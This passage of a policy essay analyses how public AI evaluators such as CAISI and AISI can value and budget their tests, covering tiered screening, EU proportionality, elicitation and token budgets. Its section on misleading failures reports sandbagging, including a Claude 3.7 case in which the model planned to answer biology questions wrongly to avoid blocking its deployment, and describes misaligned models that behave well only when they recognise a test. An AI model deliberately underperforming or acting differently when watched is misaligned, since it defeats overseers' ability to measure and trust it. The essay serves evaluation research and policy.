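According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISSI, then still called CAISI and part of the same department, seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and its head reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the testing seems to have had little effect. This is a journalist's account of private discussions, so the tests may have mattered more than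 it suggests.

An evaluator can allow for this by multiplying a test's value by the chance that the decision-maker will use the result. At a 10% chance, the $26.5 million test is worth $2.65 million. Raising that chance to 20% would add as much value as running an equally good test on a second model, if that result also has a 10% chance of being used. It may also be cheaper, since the evaluator can ask before testing who will decide, by what date, and what result would change their mind.

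An evaluator can get its results used without legal authority. AISI cannot compel developers to do anything either, but Transformer notes that AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. If a developer fixes a vulnerability because a test found it, the test has affected a decision, even if ministers never hear of it.

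Also in June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why, according to the Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

The same story revealed the center's informal reporting line to a White House office, which two former officials described anonymously. Some critics fear that the White House could alter the center's findings, or suppress them to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The story gives no example of an altered finding.

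Suppose that in the worked example a direct reporting line, such as one to the president, guarantees that the decision-maker uses every result, but someone along the way turns one in three flags into a clearance. The test would be worth only $1 million, even if the decision-maker knew how often this happened. It would be worth more than twice as much if its result arrived unaltered but had only a 10% chance of being used.

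### Other uses of a result

One reply is that governments test models for reasons beyond the next release decision. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) said evaluations would be critical for keeping policymakers and others informed, as well as for decisions about training, release and security. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) adds that testers may want to learn why models are becoming more dangerous, predict new sources of risk, or investigate remedies.

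Publishing a result lets more people use it. Senator Ted Budd argued this in a letter to two White House officials, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He pointed to CAISI's published research on security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe models. Businesses choose their own models, so a published result can be valuable even if no official acts on it. He also argued that other researchers can build on published tests. Publishing some findings would help attackers, but that is a reason to withhold particular details rather than every report.

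Testing can also work as a deterrent, because a developer that expects a government test may fix problems before submitting its model. In the example, if this lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 8%, it would save another $2.7 million per model, even though no individual result caused the saving. The effect depends on a bad result having consequences, such as a delay or bad publicity. The administration removed one of those consequences when it stopped publication.

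Results can also inform later decisions. A model that is far from being able to help make a weapon may require no action today, but its score helps an evaluator decide how soon to test the next model. This benefit does not last long because models improve quickly.

In all of these uses, someone acts differently because of the test, whether a business, a developer or the evaluator itself next year. An evaluator can count the value of these uses, but it should name the people and the decisions, because "raising awareness" is too vague to rank against anything else.

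### How medicine uses the method

Health agencies face a similar problem when they decide whether to pay for a treatment now or wait for more research, and which research to fund. In 2024 the National Health Care Institute in the Netherlands became the first health technology assessment agency to require value-of-information analysis in its guidelines, according to ISPOR. *The New Dutch Guideline for Economic Evaluations in Healthcare* lists this requirement among the most important revisions. *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* reported in 2015 that the method had gained popularity with large funders, including Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence and the US National Institutes of Health.

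It is still an unusual way to choose research. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a 2022 review, found that more than two-thirds of the approaches it covered relied on interpretive methods, such as bringing patients and doctors together to agree on priorities. About a fifth mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, and few were purely quantitative.

A trial of the method with SWOG, an American cancer research network, suggests why. Carlson, Kim and colleagues estimated the value of nine proposed clinical trials and gave the estimates to the committee that chose among the trials (*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, 2018). The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. Committee members changed their scores for eight of the nine proposals, but the estimates did not reverse any approval or rejection.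 The proposal whose score did not change had the highest estimated value, and its score was 4 on a scale where 5 is worst. Of the members who answered a survey, 42% supported adding the estimates to their reviews and 41% were neutral.

The estimates had little value in those nine cases by the method's own standard. They did change the order of the proposals, which could matter to a funder with only enough money for some proposals. Carlson and colleagues produced each estimate in the short time before the committee's review, using a deliberately simple model. A public evaluator could probably do the same before committing months of staff time to a test.

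The estimates could be negative because they assumed that doctors would act on the evidence, although a decision-maker can ignore a result. Some of the drugs were very expensive, so a successful trial could lead doctors to adopt one that cost more than its health benefits were worth by the researchers' measure.

Another lesson from ISPOR is that a decision can be clear even when the outcome is uncertain. If experts' estimates of the chance that an AI system is dangerous range from 20% to 60%, all of them are far above the 5% at which precautions are worthwhile, so learning which expert is right would not change the decision. ISPOR also points out that the agencies that pay for treatments often cannot order anyone to do the research they need. Public evaluators of AI have the same problem when a useful test requires access that a developer can refuse.

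### Attempts to value AI tests

Kaur's rule covers how strong a result must be. Other researchers have worked on different parts of the problem, but none of the work below assigns a monetary value to a public evaluator's own tests.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) calculates the price above which more evidence isn't worth buying. One of its studies used 15 public models to make choices about materials based on their band gap, an electrical property. Decisions based on benchmark results alone were wrong for 20.3% of the candidates. A more cautious rule was to decide immediately only when the benchmark evidence settled the choice, which happened 2.46% of the time, and otherwise to buy another measurement. This cut wrong decisions to 0.128%. For every 100 candidates, the rule required about 97.5 measurements and prevented about 20 errors, so a measurement was worth buying if it cost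 less than 20.7% of the cost of an error. On a dataset of toxic chemicals, where the rule prevented far fewer errors, the limit was 1.18%.

Bova and colleagues model how likely tests are to notice that a model has crossed a danger threshold. In the simplest version of their model:

Chance of detection = 1 − e^(−r × d)

Here d is how far the AI model's ability is above the threshold, and r is how sensitive the tests are in that range. If r is 1, the tests detect 39% of models half a unit above the threshold, 63% of those one unit above and 86% of those two units above. The researchers' mathematical model leaves out harms, so it doesn't give the tests a value in money, but the figures in the worked example can be used to calculate one. With these detection rates and no false alarms, which the researchers also assume, the tests would be worth nothing at half a unit, $10 million at one unit and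 $32 million at two. The tests are therefore least useful just after models become dangerous, when a warning would come earliest.

The EU AI Office must by law show that any evaluation it requires of a developer is proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) report on workshops the office held about this. They propose judging how informative an evaluation is by whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A regulator would then weigh this against the burden, including staff time, compute and disruption to the developer. They conclude that no single measure can capture how informative an evaluation is, and that weighing this against the burden remains an open challenge and requires a value judgment.

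The value of information gives a single measure of a test's worth, in money, but only for a particular decision with agreed costs. A less realistic test can be as valuable as a realistic one if both would lead to the same action. Regulators setting rules for many developers often have no single decision in mind, so they need the broader criteria. An evaluator dividing its own budget can usually be more specific about the decision.

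### What the calculation cannot handle

The biggest weakness is that somebody has to supply the probabilities. Nobody can look up the chance that a new model will help cause a disaster, and the rarest harms may have no past cases. Asking experts for forecasts before and after a study can help, but their answers are still judgments. This table repeats the worked example with different starting probabilities.

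| Chance of danger before testing | Perfect test | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $9.5M | $0 | $0 |
| 2% | $19M | $7.3M | $1.6M |
| 5% | $47.5M | $33.3M | $19M |
| 10% | $45M | $26.5M | $0 |
| 20% | $40M | $13M | $0 |
| 30% | $35M | $0 | $0 |

The weaker test, which was worthless at 10%, is worth $19 million at 5%, and few experts could defend one of those probabilities over the other. The better test is worth at least $7.3 million at any probability between 2% and 20%, so an evaluator can rely on that minimum even if it can't narrow the range further. Using a range is more honest than choosing one number, and it shows which tests' estimated values depend on a guess.

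If the chance of danger is 1% before testing, a flag from the better test would raise it only to 4.3%, and the evaluator would still not take precautions. If the chance is 30%, a clearance would lower it to just above 5%, and the evaluator would still take them. An imperfect test is most valuable when the decision is close before testing.

A test's accuracy is also uncertain. To measure sensitivity, an evaluator needs a model it knows is dangerous. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests flag the models. If a model can recognise a test and hide its ability, the true sensitivity is lower than the measured one.

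*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses, so a high score does not by itself show that a model is "dangerous". A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon when no user has the materials or the intention to make one. Conversely, an evaluator may underestimate the risk by testing a model with worse tools and less compute than its users will eventually have. To get from a test score to the chance of a $1,000 million harm, the evaluator needs a threat model and more guesses. Precautions may also not work completely. If they averted only half the harm, they would be worth their cost only above a 10% chance of danger.

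The calculation also requires a list of decisions, and evaluators cannot foresee all of them. A year before the June 2026 withdrawal, few people planning CAISI's budget would have listed "whether to use export controls against an American company's newest model". When such a question comes up, an evaluator can help only if it already has working software and people who know how to test for the threat. It makes sense to reserve some staff time for unforeseen questions, but how much is a matter of judgment.

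## When is a cheap screening test enough?

A cheap test is enough when a model clearly fails a task that is easier than the real attack. If a model cannot exploit a software flaw even after someone has pointed it to the faulty lines, it is unlikely to find and exploit one by itself. If it succeeds, the evaluator has to test further, because a model that can exploit a flaw with that much help may still be useless to an attacker.

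In tiered testing, an evaluator starts with cheap tests and moves to costlier ones only when the cheap ones cannot rule out danger. The cheap tests need to catch nearly all dangerous models (high sensitivity), but they can also flag many safe ones (low specificity). Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a screening suite flags 98% of those but clears only half of the safe ones. It would clear 450 safe models and 2 dangerous ones, so a cleared model would have about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. Of the 548 flagged models, 450 would also be safe, but the costlier tests can separate them from the dangerous ones.

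How much this saves depends on how many models the suite clears:

Expected cost per model = S + f × D

Tiered testing costs an average of S + fD per model, where S is the cost of the screening suite, D is the cost of the costlier test, and f is the share of models flagged. If S is $10,000, as in the earlier calculation, D is about $134,000 (20 person-weeks at IFP's rate), and f is 54.8%, the average is about $83,000. Over 12 models a year, tiered testing saves about $600,000 compared with giving every model the costlier test.

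The suite saves money if it clears more than about 7.5% of models. Once it is saturated and clears none, it adds $10,000 to the cost of testing each model.

### When a failure is misleading

All of this assumes that a model that fails the test lacks the ability. If weak elicitation caused the suite in the example to flag only 70% of dangerous models, it would clear 30 of them along with the 450 safe ones. A cleared model would then have a 6.3% chance of being dangerous, above the 5% at which precautions were worthwhile in the previous section.

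A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists several. The model may misread the instructions, answer in the wrong format or refuse in a way that is easy to overlook, or the company hosting it may be running a degraded version. The network, whose members are ten government institutes including AISI, CAISSI and the EU's, recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs and comparing a few early results with the developer's reported scores.

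Even careful elicitation may miss abilities that users later discover. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that fails the screening test by a wide margin is therefore a much better candidate for clearance than one that almost passes.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early example from Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It worked out the correct answers and planned to get some wrong to stay below 50%. It then suspected that the real test was of its ethics and submitted the correct answers.

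Running more tests may not solve this problem. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding model with a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means that it would sometimes write insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned model did this at random 1% of the time, passing 1,000 tests would cut the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned model that recognised every test and behaved well only during tests would pass all 1,000, so the probability would stay at 50%. The same reasoning applies to a model that hides an ability.

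OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, calls for countering sandbagging with an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. A public evaluator could also cheaply compare a model's results on related tests. If the model does well in general biology but badly on the questions closest to weapons, it needs a closer look. The International Network warns that a model may know it is being tested without mentioning it, so a transcript with no such mention does not show that the model was unaware of the test.

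Finally, the test may not match the threat model. The screening argument works only if the test task is easier than the attack in every way that matters. A test of recalling facts about viruses does not meet this condition when the threat is help with planning an experiment, because an attacker can look up the facts and use the model only for the planning. A model could therefore fail the test and still help the attacker.

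OpenAI accepts some of this risk by using biology tests as its indicators for both biological and chemical weapons, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. These tests might miss a model that is unusually strong in chemistry. Governments now have another option for chemistry. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it made through a partnership with CAISSI to help agencies assess the chemical risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

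### The EU's proportionality test

The most detailed published case for tiered testing comes from the EU AI Office's workshops on proportionality. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires any measure a regulator imposes to be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *Science*, Mougan and colleagues apply each of these three requirements to AI tests. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

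A suitable evaluation is informative enough about the risk to be worth considering at all. They define their four criteria as follows:

- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions. In cyber, that includes incomplete information, noisy inputs and human behaviour.
- Sensitive: the test can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither saturated nor so hard that every model scores close to zero.
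- Specific: the test measures abilities that matter for a particular attack or risk scenario.
- Rigorous: the test is valid and reliable by the standards of measurement science.

None of these is a simple pass or fail. Mougan and colleagues leave the minimum to be set case by case, with scientific advice.

An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as effective. The burden includes the money, time, compute and labour needed to develop and run the test. It also includes intrusiveness, such as requiring access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupting its service.

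Mougan and colleagues compare tests on a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each testing method is a curve, because an evaluator can usually learn more by adding tasks or giving the model better tools, but this increases the burden. The best available options form a frontier, along which a more effective test always means more burden. A regulator should never require a test off the frontier, because another test would reveal as much with less burden.

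Whether a cheap screening test is enough depends on how dangerous the model appears so far, how confident the regulator is in that estimate, and how large the developer is. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap methods, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to more realistic tasks if the results are inconclusive, are near the maximum score, or suggest a higher risk. Because EU law includes a precautionary principle, they give considerable weight to continuing to test until the risk estimate is reliable enough.

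Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Burden | What the result can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HonestCyberEval | Exploits planted flaws after seeing the sections of code that contain them | Low: self-contained, with a simple set-up | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of risk |
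| BountyBench | Works through a range of tasks from different stages of an attack, in conditions closer to an expert's | Higher: several systems to set up and more compute | Where in an attack the model gets stuck |
| CyberGym | Finds and exploits flaws from start to finish, in a larger and more varied set of software | Apparently the highest, mainly because of compute | How well it does in realistic conditions, with the most statistical certainty |

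Each benchmark is on the frontier, so none makes another redundant. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk. Even CyberGym would leave out other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption.

The example includes no prices or scores. Mougan and colleagues place the benchmarks on the frontier by describing their designs, so an evaluator using the graph would have to measure the costs itself.

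### Applying it to a public evaluator's own budget

The framework is about how much a regulator may demand of companies. Much of its reasoning also applies to a public evaluator that runs its own tests, even though the evaluator bears most of the burden itself. The evaluator should not pay for a test if a cheaper one is just as informative, and it should spend more on models that look more dangerous. It should also consider how intrusive a test is, because developers can refuse access.

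The biggest difference is that an evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between tests. A regulator could decide that a cyber test and a biology test are both proportionate and require both. An evaluator with $10 million may be able to afford only one, even if each would be worth its cost. The evaluator therefore has to compare tests across threats, and Mougan and colleagues' balancing step does not include that comparison.

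A public evaluator can also spread the cost of building a test over every developer's models, whereas a company that has to build one for its own model may use it only a few times. Setting up BountyBench might cost too much for one small company but be reasonable for an evaluator that will use it on 12 models.

The International Network refers evaluators with limited resources to Mougan and colleagues' article for advice on priorities. The Network's own guidance leaves open which items these evaluators should prioritize and whether running lower-compute versions of tests is good practice.

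### Rules for moving to costlier tests

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Mougan and colleagues, the code requires developers to evaluate a model more extensively depending on the results of "lighter-touch" evaluations. These fuller evaluations must be rigorous, address specific risk scenarios and match the way people are expected to use the model.

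Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, relies more on a schedule. To keep up with frequent releases, OpenAI uses automated "scalable evaluations", along with periodic "deep dives" to check that the automated tests still work. A model that reaches the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

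The evidence needed to clear a model matters as much as the thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

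OpenAI followed the logic of tiered testing here by treating a failure to rule out danger as a reason to investigate. The case also created pressure to change the rules. Version 2 of the framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Eleven days after the August announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

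A public evaluator could combine the two approaches, using the Code's rule to decide which models get the costlier test and deep dives like OpenAI's to check the screening suite. If only flagged models get the costlier test, the evaluator cannot find out how many dangerous models the suite misses. In the earlier example, giving the costlier test to one cleared model a year would cost $134,000, a little over a fifth of what tiered testing saves. One model is a tiny sample, but finding one dangerous model among those cleared would be enough reason to stop relying on the suite.

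### Shortening a test suite

Evaluators can make the first tier cheaper by using fewer questions. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the compute needed for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the models in nearly the same order. This reduction was possible because a small share of the questions often accounts for most of the differences between models. Perlitz and colleagues also designed Flash-HELM, a tiered version that runs a small test on every model and a large one only on those near the top.

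Agentic tests can be shortened much less than language tests. Hugging Face gives a reduction of 2 to 3.5 times, based on Ndzomga's method of keeping only tasks of medium difficulty, but the cuts Ndzomga reports work out to 1.8 to 3.3 times. Agentic tests usually start with dozens or hundreds of tasks, while language tests have thousands. Each agentic task also requires a long attempt, and its outcome is less predictable.

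For most public evaluators, shortening a benchmark is hardly worth the effort. Ndzomga estimates a median saving of $447 per agent across six benchmarks, which would pay for less than three hours of staff time at IFP's rate. The evaluator would also first need full results from at least 5 to 10 agents to know which tasks to keep. Shortening is more worthwhile when a test needs many repeats or when each attempt costs far more than it did on these benchmarks.

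A preserved ranking is also not enough to tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because short suites predict scores less well than ranks. When Ndzomga used the best selection method for each benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 means identical order. The predicted scores explained 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest comparison, but 65% when the scaffold was unfamiliar and 54% when Ndzomga held back a random fifth of the agents. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

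Hugging Face reports that the tinyBenchmarks project cut a 14,000-question test for language models to 100 questions and still estimated scores to within about 2%. That is accurate enough to show that a model scoring 30% is below a 60% threshold, but not that a model scoring 59% is.

The number of tasks matters even when a model fails all of them. If a model fails all 50 tasks in a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would succeed at no more than about 6% of such tasks. Ndzomga's filter cuts a 50-task benchmark to 21 tasks, and if the model fails all 21, that limit is about 13%. Real benchmarks are rarely random samples, so the true uncertainty is larger. NIST recommends in its report AI 800-3 that evaluators use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results.

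Rankings can still help if the evaluator has already tested some of the models thoroughly. Suppose it has spent months on one model and found it safe. If a new model ranks well below that one on a short suite covering the same threat, the new model probably does not need the full set of tests. If the new model ranks above every model the evaluator has cleared, the evaluator cannot tell from the ranking whether it is dangerous.

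### NIST's advice on automated benchmarks

Automated tests may be particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources, although they can't meet every goal, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI, which published a draft guide to these tests (NIST AI 800-2) in January 2026, considers them best suited to structured tasks that have verifiable answers and stay stable over time (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). They are less suitable for subjective questions or work that involves people, so they cannot replace an uplift study.

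The draft advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, and to record whether each benchmark measures it directly or by proxy. It also advises them to control costs, report the uncertainty in their scores and avoid claims the test doesn't support. CAISI warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers.

Some of this advice protects against scores that are too high, as does the International Network's suggestion to adjust prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and keep the rest for the final score. Adjusting and scoring on the same questions would exaggerate the model's ability. For a screening suite, an exaggerated score is the less harmful mistake because it leads only to an unnecessary follow-up test, whereas an underestimate could clear a dangerous model. Turning off internet access, for example, prevents cheating but also removes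 a tool that a real attacker would have. If a model fails offline, it makes sense to repeat the test online before clearing it.

Repeated attempts matter for the same reason. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models to argue that evaluators should treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The researchers are mainly concerned with businesses that need an agent to succeed every time, but an attacker may need only one success. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each try, a test with one attempt would miss that ability 90% of the time, and a test with eight attempts would miss it 43% of the time.

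The draft mentions that assessments of serious risks may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour. For dangerous abilities, evaluators should usually look at the best attempt, because an average would hide a rare success.

### Which models can a screening suite still clear?

A screening suite that is useless for the newest models may still work well for weaker ones. The International Network tells evaluators of the most advanced models to check for saturation before choosing a public benchmark.

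The Virology Capabilities Test is already too easy for the strongest models. Other biology suites may still be hard enough, so an evaluator has to check each one against recent models.

The same thing happened quickly in cyber, according to OpenAI's assessments. In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below the High threshold in all three of its categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. By March 2026, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability. Astra reached Critical less than six months later.

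A model like Astra should have little trouble with HonestCyberEval, where it would be shown the code containing the flaw. For cyber tests of the leading companies' newest models, an evaluator can probably skip tests of this kind and start with realistic agentic ones. A quick run of an old suite may still be worthwhile, because a surprisingly low score would suggest a faulty set-up or a model that is deliberately underperforming.

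Screening remains more useful for smaller models and for those some way behind the most capable ones. CAISI has evaluated open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but developers release many more such models than it could examine closely. Anyone can download an open-weight model, improve it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. An evaluator should therefore clear one through screening only if it falls far short on the test's dangerous tasks with its refusals switched off or bypassed.

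## How much compute does an agentic test need?

An agentic test needs a token budget large enough that raising it further would barely change the result. The token budget is the amount of text a model may process on one task before the test stops it. AISI found that until late 2025 a larger budget rarely helped, because models got stuck early. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten recent models that AISI tested on hacking tasks were all still solving more tasks as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

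### Why the score is a curve

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 40 of them within 2.5 million tokens, 52 within 10 million and 60 within 50 million. Its score would be 40%, 52% or 60%, depending on the token limit. An evaluator that stopped at 2.5 million would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't solve 20 tasks that it solves with more tokens. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

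To draw the curve, an evaluator runs every attempt at the highest budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. The score at any smaller budget t is then:

S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all attempts

This assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. METR (2026) points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that an agent that knows its budget might do the same. How much this matters in practice is unclear.

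McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measure whether a curve is still rising at the cap by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀(2)

They treat the curve as flat if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. The hacking suite had 71 tasks with five attempts each, so one success during the last doubling adds 0.28 points and two add 0.56. Two such successes out of 355 attempts are therefore enough for a curve to count as rising. An evaluator looking for a rare but dangerous ability may want a standard this strict, but chance can easily decide whether a curve meets it.

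### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens for a task can give the model one attempt of 50 million or ten attempts of 5 million. A long attempt gives the model room to explore, notice mistakes and recover from them. Separate attempts help if the model tends to commit early to a bad approach, because each one starts fresh.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used the same total number of tokens for each and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it.

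| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget above which ten attempts did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
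| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget into short attempts helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only has to answer a question. On the other three, where the model works through many steps with tools, splitting helped only when each attempt was long enough to make meaningful progress. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, suggests this is because successful attempts at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 5 million will probably all fail. The newest models also gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split.

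For agentic tests of dangerous abilities, an evaluator should first make each attempt long enough, then spend what is left on repeats. Counting the best of ten attempts assumes that the user can recognise the one that worked. A hacker usually can, because the break-in either succeeds or fails, but an amateur with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which is right.

A test should also tell the model whether its answers are correct when a real attacker would have that feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points if the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points if they did not.

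### What AISI found in 2026

AISI's *More compute, more capability* combines the benchmark study with the institute's cyber results. In the hacking suite, about 8% of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of those took up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. AISI defines the time horizon as the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's 50%.

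The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the lower budget, they would instead double every two and a half months at the higher one. A government that planned its defences around the low-budget trend would expect new abilities to arrive later than they do.

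A fixed budget has this effect because longer tasks take more tokens, so it cuts off the longest ones first. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt on 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use rose roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If an hour-long task takes 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task should take between 16 million and 40 million. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, fits that range, since no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

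Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of this happens because bigger tasks take more work, as they do for people, rather than because models get better by thinking longer. The evaluator has to pay for the tokens either way, but the distinction affects how to interpret the result. If a long task needs 30 million tokens, that is a reason to raise the cap, but not evidence that 30 million tokens would make a weak model good at hacking.

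The 14-hour figure is less certain than the general finding. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task used to estimate it. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon at that budget.

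The direction of the effect has more support. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and two simulated attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models from every release period do plateau, but that the largest useful budget grows over time. An evaluator therefore has to recheck its cap with each generation of models.

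### Where more compute helps less

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Longer attempts therefore helped little, but ten short attempts did far better than one long one.

On software tasks, most of the improvement from extra tokens comes within the budgets that published tests already allow, which are up to about 7 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the smaller gains that McFadyen and colleagues found, 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, because they measured the effect of exceeding the usual budgets.

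Extra compute may also help more with hacking than with defending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, runs that cost more did not reliably do better. AISI suspects that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. None of these studies tested work on biological or chemical weapons, so an evaluator would have to measure for itself how success changes with compute in those domains.

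### The bill for one model

An evaluator running 78 hacking tasks ten times each would make 780 attempts. In a joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), British, European and Australian evaluators also made ten attempts per task, and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. At that limit, the 780 attempts could use up to 1.95 billion tokens. A limit of 50 million would raise the maximum to 39 billion.

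In March 2026, AISI said its most expensive attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost just under $60. If that attempt used its whole budget, the price was about $1.20 per million tokens. This is far below the list prices of expensive models, probably because of the caching discount. The table also shows a price five times as high, for a more expensive model or one without the discount.

| Limit per attempt | Most tokens the test could use | Highest cost at $1.20 per million | Highest cost at $6 per million |
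| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 million | 1.95 billion | $2,340 | $11,700 |
| 50 million | 39 billion | $46,800 | $234,000 |

The actual cost should be much lower than the maximum, because many attempts end before they reach the limit. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, the whole test would cost $7,800. Testing 12 models a year would cost about $94,000, or $562,000 if every attempt used its full budget. CAISSI has an estimated $0.7 million a year for compute, so at AISI's prices it could afford the larger limit for cyber tests. At five times those prices, the average cost would be $468,000 a year, leaving little for testing any other threat.

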